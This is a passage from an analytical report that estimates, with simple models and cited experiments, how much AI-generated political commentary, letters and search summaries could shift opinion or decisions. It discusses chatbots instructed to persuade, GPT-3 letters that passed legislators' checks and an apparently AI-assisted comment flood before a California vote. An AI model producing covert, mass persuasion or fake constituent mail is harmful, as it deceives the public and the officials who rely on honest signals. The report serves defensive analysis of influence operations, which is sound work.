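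The Sun may also have influenced people who never read it, through conversations with those who did. The 11-point estimate could be too high, because the survey reached only 908 people on Merseyside in two decades. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 18 points. Even a 5-point effect would have required nearly half of the readers the paper lost to change sides, if nobody else did.

The study therefore makes it likely that years of one-sided coverage can move opinion much further than one article does, but it can't give a precise value for m. Cognition and Culture's *A natural experiment of gradual & contingent cultural causation* points out that the study doesn't claim the boycott was the main reason for pro-European views on Merseyside.

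Foos and Bischof expect effects this large only when an issue is new to most people and the coverage is one-sided. They expect small effects or none on a prominent issue with strong arguments on both sides. Coverage also has more influence if readers come for something else, as many Sun readers came for the sport and celebrity news. A new site full of foreign-policy editorials lacks that kind of content to bring readers back every day.

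### A model of fading and repetition

A simple model combines the two processes:

**this month's effect = retained share × last month's effect + effect of the new reading**

Suppose a reader sees one article a month, each article adds as much as the first, and 40% of the effect carries over from month to month, which is close to what remained a month after the AI conversations described earlier. If the first article has an effect of 1, the total is 1.4 after the second and 1.56 after the third. It levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1.67, because the reader then loses as much each month as the new article adds. If one reading shifts opinion by 6 points (b = 6), opinion at that level would be 10 points from where it started just after each article and 4 points just before the next.

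If every article after the first adds only half as much, the total levels off at 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 times the effect of the first article. Repetition then only keeps the effect from disappearing. *Maintaining partisan identity through political communication* found something similar in a survey that questioned 268 people 22 times. Messages from people's own side helped maintain their attachment to a party, and strong attachments tended to weaken without those messages.

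The model's main weakness is that it assumes the effect shrinks by the same share every month. Real effects seem to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If 40% of the effect carried over from each month to the next, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but about 15% of the effect of the AI conversations remained after roughly that long. Hill and colleagues also found that curves with slowing decay best fitted the effects of the presidential adverts. If the model instead keeps 40% of the effect after the first month and then loses a tenth of what remains each month, it fits both results from the AI conversations, although they come from different experiments.

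The table gives the total just after each monthly article, in multiples of one reading.

| Assumptions | 2nd article | 3rd | 12th | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% retained every month, equal articles | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 40% retained every month, later articles half as strong | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Slowing decay, equal articles | 1.40 | 1.76 | 3.74 | 5.00 |
| Slowing decay, later articles half as strong | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.94 | 2.50 |

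The second and third rows start with the same first article, but their final totals differ by a factor of six. Constant decay is hard to distinguish from slowing decay in experiments that last a few weeks, because the totals separate only after several months. A null result after two weeks and a large effect after several years, as on Merseyside, can therefore both be correct.

The Sun provides a rough check. It published 62 editorials on European integration between 1996 and 2000, or about one a month. If b is 6, the two rows with slowing decay imply that a regular reader's opinion would eventually shift by 15 to 30 points. If opinions were evenly spread, that would move 15% to 30% of readers across the middle of the scale. This is a large effect, but too small to account for the Merseyside estimates, perhaps because the Sun's news stories had the same slant as its editorials.

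Returns must diminish when people read more often. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, about 97% remains from one day to the next. If a daily article always added its full effect, the total would level off at about 33 times the effect of one reading. With a b of 6, that is about 200 points on a 100-point scale.

### Why a thousand articles can be one message

A given reader will never see most of a thousand articles, and those they do see may add little after the first. Suppose a reader learns from the first article that sanctions have made food more expensive in the target country. They learn nothing new from a second article that makes the same point in different words. The second article can remind them of the argument and restore some of the effect that had faded, but this only brings the total effect back to about where it was after the first. Repetition can stop adding to the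 effect after very few readings.

Repetition might add more when the articles vary. The Dutch participants for whom repetition worked read four different articles, although all four had the same emphasis. In the AI conversations, each additional checkable claim was associated with a slightly larger effect. An article with a new argument, new evidence or a response to recent events may therefore have some of the effect of a first reading.

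Any position has a limited number of good arguments. A language model can reword them endlessly, but it can't increase the number of true and relevant facts about, say, a border dispute. If each argument has half the effect of the one before it, five arguments together have 1.94 times the effect of the first, and adding more would never bring the total to 2.

### Setting m

The following values are judgements based on this evidence:

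| What the reader has read | m |
|---|---|
| One article, earlier the same day | 1 |
| One article, ten days to a month ago | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| One article, about ten months ago | up to 0.15 |
| One article a month, all with much the same argument | 0.8 to 1.7, with 1 as a middle value |
| Years of varied, one-sided coverage of an issue on which few people have settled views | 2 to 4 |

The last row depends heavily on the Merseyside study and on the assumption that decay slows, so it suits a high estimate but not a typical one. For readers who already distrust the source, m could be below these values or even negative, as with the climate messages. Decay rates from real campaigns may already include some of the effect of opposing messages, so an estimate that uses them should reduce the effect less through c to avoid counting those messages twice.

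The worst mistake is to multiply b by the number of articles published. At 6 points each, thirty editorials would shift opinion by 180 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Multiplying b by the average number of articles each person read is also wrong, though less obviously.

For example, suppose a site had 100,000 readers over the past year, of whom 90,000 read one article about a month ago and 10,000 read one every month. The average is 2.1 articles per reader. If m is 0.4 for the occasional readers and 1 for the regular ones, the average m is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. Using 2.1 in place of 0.46 would make the estimated shift in public opinion more than four times too large.

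## What framing, opposing arguments and party loyalties do to the effect

The calculations so far assume that readers see only one side of the argument. Outside an experiment, someone who reads an editorial in favour of arming an ally may also hear an opposition leader attack the plan, or may already have made up their mind. The factor c is the share of the effect that remains under these conditions. It is the hardest of the five factors to measure, because most experiments add only one or two features of ordinary politics at a time.

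### One shipment, two editorials

Framing means changing opinion by stressing one aspect of an issue over others. If a government plans to send an ally $2 billion worth of air-defence missiles, one editorial might discuss the cities the missiles would protect and what other allies would conclude if the help didn't come. Another might discuss hospital wards closing at home and what else $2 billion could pay for. Both can be accurate, yet they may leave readers with different opinions of the plan.

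*Reality Bites* (Bechtel, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2015) explains that a frame works by bringing to mind beliefs that people already hold and that apply to the question. A reader who cares about both alliances and hospitals may lean towards whichever they have just been thinking about, but an editorial that mentions alliances won't make someone care about them if they never have. Fact-checkers can do little about a frame if every statement in it is true, so the main remedy is an article that stresses the other aspect of the question.

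*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 framing experiments on political subjects. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. In the more realistic experiments, where frames competed, the effects on opinion were small.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen popularised the usual convention that a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) and a medium one about 0.5. If opinions have an SD of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, a small effect is 5 points and a medium one is 12.5. The labels are loose, so a "medium" effect could easily be 9 points or 15.

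12.5 points is probably too high a value for b, because many framing experiments compare people who read one frame with people who read the opposite one. The difference between the two groups then combines two shifts. If the editorial about cities raises support for the missiles by 6 points and the one about hospitals lowers it by 6, their readers end up 12 points apart, but each editorial moved its own readers by only 6 points, which is the middle value of b.

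An estimate also should not add a framing effect to b, because the op-eds behind the range for b already stressed some aspects of their subjects and left out others, so their measured effects include framing. Emphasis may also matter less than the information in an article. Leeper and Slothuus take this view in their 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed? How Information More than Emphasis Changes Opinions*, and it fits the finding that AI models persuaded best when told to supply facts.

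### When people read both sides

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) gave people arguments about limiting urban growth and about whether to let a hate group hold a rally. They had first tested which arguments people found strong or weak. Some participants read one side and others read both.

Strong arguments moved opinion, while weak ones had little effect even when people read them more than once. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. A weak argument paired with a strong opposing one could even push people towards the strong side. Publishing many poor automated articles may therefore achieve nothing where good opposing ones are available, or may help the opponents.

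The order of the messages also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about each message as it arrived had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read first.

Given the decay rates in the previous section, the order in which readers see opposing articles could make a large difference. Suppose two equally good articles on opposite sides each move a reader by 6 points, and 40% of an effect remains after a month. A reader who sees both on the same day ends where they started. A reader who sees the article in favour a month before the article against ends up 3.6 points further against (0.4 × 6 − 6), and the reverse order moves them 3.6 points in favour. An estimate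 for a particular date, such as a parliamentary vote, therefore depends partly on which side's article readers saw last.

### What cancelling out means for an estimate

Two opposing articles can each have an effect even when together they leave average opinion unchanged. Suppose average support for the missiles is 50 points. It rises to 56 among people who read only the article in favour, falls to 44 among people who read only the article against, and stays at 50 among people who read both. The article in favour still raises support in the last group by 6 points, because without it their support would have been 44.

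An estimate can measure what a particular operator's commentary adds to a debate that would have taken place anyway. Opposing articles that would have appeared regardless don't reduce that effect, unless they also make readers harder to persuade. Replies that the commentary provokes do reduce its effect, because they wouldn't have appeared otherwise.

The other question is how far opinion ends up from where it began, once both sides have published. Every opposing message counts here, so Amsalem and Zoizner's comparison is more useful. If competition reduces a medium effect to a small one, about 40% of it remains (0.2 ÷ 0.5). That ratio is rough because it uses the conventional values for "medium" and "small" and compares different sets of experiments.

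People who say that propaganda from two sides "cancels out" are usually talking about the combined effect of both campaigns, but a government that wants to know what a hostile campaign did to its public needs to know the effect of that campaign alone.

### The Swiss vote on deportation

Experiments on obscure subjects can't show what one more message does during an intense campaign. Bechtel and colleagues tested this in Switzerland in November 2010, in the week before a referendum on automatically deporting foreign residents who commit certain crimes. The right-wing Swiss People's Party, which had proposed the measure, presented it as a matter of public safety, while the Social Democrats opposed it as a breach of human rights. It passed with 53% of the vote.

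The researchers divided a representative sample of voters into seven groups. Six received a party's position, an argument, or both, for or against the measure. The seventh received no message. Across all voters, none of these messages had a robust effect on support for the measure.

The average hid some shifts in opinion. Supporters of the People's Party tended to favour deportation more whichever side's message they saw, while supporters of the Social Democrats, if anything, favoured it less. The reaction was strongest among People's Party supporters who knew little about politics, but among Social Democrats it appeared mostly in the better informed.

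If 30% of voters move 4 points one way and 30% move 4 points the other way, the two camps end up 8 points further apart, but average opinion doesn't change. The formula measures only the average shift, so it would give zero despite the polarisation.

The result suggests that c can be close to zero on a prominent issue late in a campaign. The campaign as a whole may still have influenced voters, because most had probably heard the main arguments before the experiment began. Bechtel and colleagues make this point in explaining why a new message should affect well-informed people less. The same arguments could have had a large effect six months earlier.

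Evidence from American elections is similar. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate was zero. One exception was contact long before election day, which persuaded people when researchers measured the effect immediately, though this faded. A vote between two parties is probably harder to change than an opinion about missiles, so these experiments give a lower limit for the effect on most foreign-policy opinions.

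### What politicians say about wars

Most people can't judge a distant war for themselves, so many rely on the known positions of politicians or parties they trust, which researchers call "cues". In *Assuming the Costs of War*, Berinsky (2007) used surveys from the Second World War and the Iraq war to test whether Americans weigh a war's costs against its benefits, and found little evidence that they do. When political leaders disagreed about a war, the public divided as well, and when leaders agreed, the public gave them great freedom to fight it.

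Politicians also pay attention to polls, so some of that agreement may come from leaders following the public. Experiments avoid this problem, and several have found that cues matter. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* cites work by Hill and Huber (2019), who showed people how each party had voted on bills in Congress and found that they moved closer to the positions of their own party's politicians. The paper also gives reasons to think that cues sometimes have little effect, and examines whether people follow their party less on issues they care about.

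In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2017) examined the limits of these cues across a range of international issues. The speaker's party mattered a great deal on issues that had already divided the public along party lines, while on other issues people were more willing to respond to the information itself, whichever party it came from.

An article by an unknown or invented author lacks the advantage of a trusted politician's name, but it also avoids the hostility that a rival party's name can provoke. Bechtel and colleagues cite a study of two Pennsylvania elections in which a liberal group's endorsement of Democratic candidates reduced their support among Republicans. Automated commentary without a party label should have the most effect on issues that the parties haven't yet fought over, because once party leaders take sides, many people can simply follow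 them.

### Arguments against a party leader's position

A leader's opposition might offset an article's effect by pushing opinion the other way, or reduce that effect by making people stop listening to the argument. Only the second would lower c for an operator's contribution to the debate.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested which of these happens, using 24 current policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position.

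Party leaders' positions influenced opinion, but people didn't ignore or discount arguments against those positions, according to MIT Sloan (2023). In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand describes people as treating the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence and combining them. The pattern held across many issues and demographic groups. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the results.

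Suppose an article raises a reader's support for the missiles by 6 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 8. If support starts at 50, it ends at 48 after the reader sees both. Without the article it would have fallen to 42, so the article still had an effect even though support fell overall.

The experiment made the leaders' side weaker than it usually is, because participants learned the leader's position but not the reasons for it. Outside the experiment, friendly newspapers and broadcasters supply those reasons every day. An article that has to compete with them as well as with the leader's name may have less effect than it did in the experiment.

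This result is hard to reconcile with the Swiss one, in which messages moved some voters in the opposite direction to the one intended. Some of the difference probably comes from how much of the information was new to people. The Swiss voters were at the end of an intense campaign, while the American participants read evidence on two dozen subjects, some of which they may have thought about very little. The Swiss backlash also appeared in subgroups, where results are less certain than for a whole sample. The American result is the better guide for an ordinary foreign-policy question, and it is a reason not to set c near zero just because the parties disagree.

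### Warning people about AI

A warning is a counter-message that makes people more careful about the source without addressing the subject. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested one on 3,208 Americans. In a few sentences, it told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. Participants then discussed a political topic with a chatbot that tried to change their minds.

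In the first experiment, 1,992 people talked to GPT-4.1 about housing policy, and the warning reduced the change in their opinions by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, though this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. A version that also told people which side the chatbot would argue for reduced the change by 3.5 points, which was not significantly different from the general warning.

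Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimated the reduction at 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The warning had no significant effect on people's overall trust in AI.

The 48% figure is an average of percentage reductions across the experiments. When the results are pooled in points instead, the warnings reduced persuasion by 2.06 points, compared with a shift of 8.42 points among people who saw no warning, which is a 24% reduction. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so 24% isn't a better estimate than 48%, but the gap is a reason to treat "cut persuasion by half" with some care.

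The true reduction might also be larger. The chatbot usually argued against the person's starting opinion, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. Some of the 8.42 points may be this drift, which no warning about AI could prevent. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

The result is less certain to apply to articles, because the participants saw the warning just before they met the chatbot and knew they were talking to a machine. Someone reading an editorial published under an invented name has no reason to remember a warning about AI. Orchinik and Rand based their warning on the theory that people resist when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. In the experiment described earlier, labels naming an AI as the author made no measurable difference to persuasion, perhaps because a label doesn't mention a motive.

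Warnings also reach only some readers. If 20% of an article's readers had recently seen a warning, and it halved the article's effect on them, the average effect across all readers would fall by only 10%. A warning campaign that reached everyone could do much more, but it would face the same competition for attention as the commentary.

### Revealing a foreign source

Naming the government behind an outlet should give readers an even clearer reason to be wary, but the evidence is mixed on whether it reduces the outlet's influence. Carter and Carter found that RT still moved Americans' views of their country's role in the world when participants were told that the Russian government finances it. In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, Nassetta and Gross (2020) found that a label naming the Russian government as RT's funder could reduce the effect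 of a misleading election video, but only when the label was too prominent to miss.

The experiments tested different kinds of claims. A viewer who learns that Russia paid for a false story about an American election has an obvious reason to reject it, but an argument that the United States should do less abroad can seem reasonable even to someone who knows who is making it. Disclosing the source should therefore reduce the effect of invented facts more than the effect of opinions that many citizens already share.

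Timing also limits how much disclosure can reduce the effect. Investigators often expose a covert influence operation months after it published its articles, when most of the effect has already faded, and many of the readers will never learn of the exposure. Estimates of the shift in opinion during a campaign should therefore leave out any reduction from later exposure.

### If both sides have the same models

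Almost everyone can use language models, so people often argue that the models' effects will cancel out. If a government's supporters can produce persuasive editorials in any quantity, its critics can too. Models can also help people check claims and write replies quickly.

But equal access to models doesn't give the two sides equal audiences. Suppose each side's articles move their readers 6 points toward its own position. If both sides reach 5% of the public, the net shift is zero. If one reaches 5% and the other 1%, the net shift is 0.05 × 6 − 0.01 × 6 = 0.24 points, which is 80% of the shift the larger side would produce unopposed.

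The effects of opposing commentary cancel out only in the average. If the two sides reach separate audiences, those audiences move apart, and the country can find it harder to agree even though its average opinion hasn't changed.

In some situations, there is hardly any opposing side to do the cancelling:

- **One-sided media.** Where a government controls the main outlets, critics may have excellent models and no way to reach the public.
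- **Obscure issues.** Nobody may bother to answer an article about fishing rights between two distant countries. Readers are also unlikely to know their party's position, if it has one.
- **Fast crises.** In the first days after an attack or a coup, commentary can reach people before opponents have agreed on a reply and before politicians have settled on a position. Replies can still arrive later, and the tendency to give more weight to the latest message then works in their favour.

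The conditions that raise c often lower another factor. A government that controls the press was probably publishing the same arguments before it had a language model, so s is close to 1 and automation adds little. Few people read about obscure disputes, so r is tiny. A crisis is the main exception, because interest in foreign news rises sharply, many people have no settled opinion, and the shift in opinion may matter most before it fades.

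### Setting c

For most contested foreign policy questions in a country with a free press, a reasonable range for c is 0.3 to 0.6, with 0.4 as a middle value. The middle value comes from assuming that about 80% of the effect remains after people choose what to read, and that about half of that remains after they see counter-messages (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4).

The reduction for choice is small because readers who already sympathise with an article still move towards its view. In the op-ed experiments, Republicans and Democrats both moved towards the views in the libertarian articles, although Republicans were more likely to agree with them beforehand. The figure is set at 80% because people who choose to read about foreign affairs have firmer opinions. It shouldn't be much lower, because b's middle value is already close to the result for the elite sample.

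Estimates of the share of people who change sides need a larger reduction. If half the participants in an experiment disagreed with an article but only 30% of its real readers do, the share left to win over is only 60% as large (0.30 ÷ 0.50). The factor for choice is then about 0.6, and c falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

The factor of one half for counter-messages is a compromise between conflicting results. The Swiss experiment suggests a factor near zero, framing experiments with competing messages suggest about 0.4, and the American experiment on party leaders suggests that nearly all of the effect could remain.

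| Situation | c |
|---|---|
| A prominent issue late in a campaign, with parties on opposite sides | 0 to 0.2 |
| A contested foreign-policy question in a country with a free press | 0.3 to 0.6, with 0.4 as a middle value |
| An obscure question on which few people publish anything | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| One-sided media, or the first days of a crisis | 0.8 to 1 |

These values are judgements, and they suit estimates of how far opinion ends up from where it began. The upper half of each range is better for estimating what one operator adds to a debate that would have happened anyway. If readers know who the source is and dislike it, c can be negative, as with the Chinese state media clips shown to Americans.

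An estimate that uses the value of m for a month after reading should also take c from the upper half of its range, because that value may already reflect the effect of some opposing messages. A warning should lower c only for the readers who saw it. For example, if c is 0.4 and a warning seen by a fifth of readers halves the effect on them, c falls to 0.36.

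## Effects on the news agenda, on officials and on chatbot answers

The formula covers people who change their position on a question after reading commentary about it. Commentary can also affect people who never read it. An editorial may prompt a newspaper to cover a conflict it had ignored, or persuade an official who has a vote on the matter. A chatbot may repeat a site's claims to someone who has never heard of the site.

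### From Chapel Hill to controlled tests

Research on agenda-setting began in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters what they saw as the main issues and compared the answers with how much attention the news media gave to each of five issues, including foreign policy. The correlation between voters' concern and media coverage was 0.97 out of a possible 1.

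A correlation that high is possible even if coverage has only a small effect. Suppose newspapers run 10, 20 and 30 stories on three issues. If 10%, 20% and 30% of people name those issues as the most important, the correlation is 1, and ten extra stories correspond to 10 more percentage points. If 19%, 20% and 21% name them, the correlation is still 1, but ten extra stories correspond to only 1 more point.

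The correlation doesn't show what caused what, either. A war makes editors commission stories and also worries people who never read them. And editors cover what their readers already care about.

Experiments avoid this problem by controlling what people see. In research published in 1982, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch evening newscasts for several days, and added stories to some broadcasts. People who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence came to consider defence a more important problem. This shows that coverage can cause concern, but not how much concern ordinary coverage causes, because the researchers chose what the participants watched.

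### One set of data, 20 analyses

The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers analyse it. In *A Matter of Perspective?*, Geiß (2022) analysed 21,537 interviews and 24,463 news stories from three German election campaigns in 20 ways, combining five study designs with four methods of estimating which news people had seen. In all 20 analyses, more coverage of an issue was associated with more public concern about it.

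To compare the sizes, Geiß imagined an issue that 10% of people consider the most important, and calculated what would happen if the average person saw ten more stories about it.

| What the analysis compares | Rise in the share naming the issue (percentage points of people) |
|---|---|
| Issues, using totals for each campaign | 10 to 17 |
| Individuals at one point in time | 5 to 9 |
| The same individuals at two points in time | 2 to 5 |
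| Issues, using totals of those individual changes | 3 to 4 |
| Issues from day to day | 1 to 2 |

The Chapel Hill study compared issues using totals, the design that gives the largest figure here. Geiß considers changes within the same individuals the best guide to causes, and those give 2 to 5 points. The day-to-day figure is probably too low, because that analysis controls for the previous day's answers and so leaves out concern that had already built up. The effect of one story isn't a tenth of any of these figures, because the first few stories have more effect than later ones in Geiß's models.

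News coverage explained up to 27.6% of the variation in the campaign totals but at most 0.9% of the variation in how individuals' answers changed. A country's list of worries can therefore follow the news fairly closely even though the news poorly predicts what any one person worries about.

The effect was strongest in 2009, weakest in 2013 and partly recovered in 2017, so the German data don't show a steady decline as people gained more media to choose from. These results may not apply to other countries. *What influences media effects on public perception?* (Vu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) compared 16 countries on five continents and found that the strength of agenda-setting varied with economic development and media freedom, and with people's age, education and political ideology.

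### Thirty-five coin flips

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, randomised real news coverage. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, refugees or climate, and each prepared a piece of reporting or opinion on it. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on the subject, and flipped a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish in. They compared the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in the two weeks.

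King and colleagues ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. On average, the outlets published about three more articles on the policy area than usual. The number of posts rose by 4,442 on the first day, or 19.4%, and by 13,166 over six days. They describe the total as a 62.7% increase, but that compares six days of extra posts with one day's normal volume. Compared with a normal six days, the increase was 10.4%.

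About 3,300 more people than usual posted on the first day, so a few busy accounts can't explain the rise. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across regions. It had faded to about zero by the sixth day.

The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' side. King and colleagues point out that this could happen without anyone changing their mind. If 1,000 posts are evenly split and the articles lead to 104 more, 77 of them supportive, the share in favour rises from 50% to 52.3% because the articles prompted more supporters than opponents to post.

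The figures are also imprecise. To save money, the researchers kept adding experiments until the results were statistically significant, which tends to inflate the estimates. A rough confidence interval for the main effect runs from about zero to twice the estimate. The shift in the balance of opinion became statistically significant only when they combined five or six days.

Only about 570 of the extra posts were about the articles' own subjects. The other 12,600 or so were about the wider policy area, as when an article about one immigration protest leads people to post about immigration in general. The articles brought only about 26,700 extra page views, or two for each extra post. That figure is probably too low, but few readers post about what they read, so either the discussion spread far beyond the people who opened the articles, or the true increase in posts was smaller than the estimate.

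Even so, this is the best evidence that a few articles can change what a country talks about, even when the outlets publishing them aren't large. Large outlets may have much bigger effects. King and colleagues found that discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% in a day after the New York Times covered a study on fracking and drinking water, although they picked that example because little else on the subject was in the news.

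### What an established outlet adds

The outlets in these experiments already had readers and mailing lists, and they promoted the articles as they normally would. A machine-written article in such an outlet, even if its fake author had fooled the editors, could plausibly start as much discussion as a human-written one. The discussion began with people opening the articles, so a thousand articles on sites that nobody visits could not have the same effect. An automated article that replaces a human one on the same subject wouldn't add to the discussion either.

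The Twitter data can't show whether individual readers changed their views. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, tested this with Focus Online, a large German news site. About 15,200 visitors saw a copy of its home page containing a short item on crime, unemployment, renewable energy or the gender pay gap. Some items were true and others false, and they appeared either as news or as sponsored content, which outsiders pay to place.

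After reading a true news item saying that crime had fallen, 68.5% of participants answered correctly that it had. After reading a false item saying that crime had risen, 35.2% answered correctly, a difference of 33 percentage points. The difference was 24 points when the same items appeared as sponsored content from an invented site called TruthExpress. Differences in attitudes and policy preferences were close to zero for all four topics.

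This doesn't contradict the op-ed experiments. The German items were a few sentences long and didn't argue for a policy, and some of the questions had little to do with them. For example, people who had read about crime rates were asked whether they supported facial recognition in public places. But the result is a reason not to assume that a claim has changed people's policy views just because many of them believe it.

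The result for TruthExpress also suggests that an unknown source can be nearly as convincing as a famous one once people are reading it. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* similarly reports that unfamiliar local and foreign outlets influenced opinion about as much as established ones among people exposed to them. Their main handicap was that people avoided them. An unfamiliar name therefore seems to lower r more than b.

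### When a few readers decide

Suppose ten members of a 20-member parliamentary committee read an automated analysis of an arms deal they will vote on. In a country of 50 million adults, r is 0.00002%, and the formula gives an effect on public opinion of practically zero, even though the analysis has reached half of the committee.

People in such positions are open to persuasion. The professionals in the elite sample of the op-ed study moved 7 points on average. However, briefings, colleagues and party instructions also influence officials, so a change in their private views may not change how they vote.

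The effect on policy also depends on how close the vote is. Winning over two members of the majority would reverse a committee's 11 to 9 decision, while winning over three would not change a 15 to 5 decision. An average shift in opinion doesn't show whether the decision would change.

Journalists are another small audience that can matter a great deal, because they have readers of their own. If a columnist at a national newspaper repeats an argument from an obscure site, it reaches everyone who reads the column. Journalists and officials who use social media to judge public opinion may also mistake a burst of posts, like the one King and colleagues produced, for a change in that opinion.

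### Letters that look like public opinion

Politicians can misjudge what their voters want even without automated commentary. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 politicians about their constituents' views on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state-level politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. One possible reason is that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators.

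If letters shape these impressions, automated letters could distort them. Suppose an office receives 100 letters about an aid package, 40 of them in favour. Adding 200 automated letters in favour would raise the share of supportive mail from 40% to 80% without any change in public opinion.

People flooded officials with fake comments before language models were good enough to help. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over others. It received 21.7 million. One campaign generated more than 8 million, and a student on the other side used a script to submit 7 million. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique.

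A language model can make every letter different. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe testing whether legislators would notice that a model had written the letters. In 2020, they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by the students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

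The response rate for GPT-3's emails was only 2 percentage points lower than for the students'. The rates were almost identical on guns and health care, and GPT-3's was slightly but not significantly higher on education. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, GPT-3's rate was about 4 points lower.

Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office had found the email credible, reasoning that busy legislators wouldn't answer something obviously robotic. But an office might send a standard reply to every email without reading it closely. The experiment included no obviously fake emails, which could have shown whether the offices were checking at all. It also didn't measure whether the emails changed anyone's opinion or vote. The safest conclusion is that GPT-3's emails passed whatever checks the offices had in 2020.

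GPT-3 made mistakes that gave it away, such as an email from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. Newer models make fewer of them, but legislators now have more reason to suspect that a machine wrote to them than they did in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, are studying how such awareness affects political attitudes and communication.

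Congressional offices now use chatbots to sort constituents' mail, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). One model may therefore write a letter that another model summarises, and the legislator may see only a count of letters for and against. The 2020 response rates may no longer hold.

### A flood of comments and a 7–5 vote

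The clearest recent case is in Southern California, where the regional air-quality board voted seven to five in June 2025 to reject a plan to charge fees on gas-powered heaters and furnaces. The board had received more than 20,000 comments against the plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. A typical item on the board's agenda attracts only a handful.

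The agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the message sent in their name. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, as CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reported.

Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. GovTech republished the story under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which states this as fact. But according to the article, it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick did not respond to requests for comment. A federal prosecutor had also threatened the board with a legal challenge, and by the campaign organiser's count, almost 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups opposed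 the plan. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails or any of these other pressures could have been decisive.

A flood of AI-assisted submissions can come from real people. In 2026, a Sydney go-kart track at risk of losing its lease asked its supporters for help, and they used AI to help send the city council 3,682 submissions. The previous record was 800, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. The operator boasted that council staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 23 hours, though sorting and answering the submissions would take longer.

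These supporters were real people, so a council that ignored their submissions because AI had helped write them would have misjudged local opinion. American agencies face the same problem. Some are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators should rely more on polls and town meetings and less on the volume of mail. That would be harder to do for foreign policy, because there may be no local poll on an obscure treaty.

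### Summaries at the top of a search page

Search engines now often show an AI-written summary alongside their results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how much such a summary affects opinion. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results by GPT-4o, which had been instructed to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

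| Effect of the summary, in points out of 100 | Benefits only | Harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Support for a related policy | 1.3 (not significant) | 6.8 |

The figures are converted from the researchers' six-point scales, and each shows how far opinion moved towards the summary's side. A summary of harms changed attitudes about 5 points more when it appeared at the top of the page than in the middle, but its position made no significant difference to policy support.

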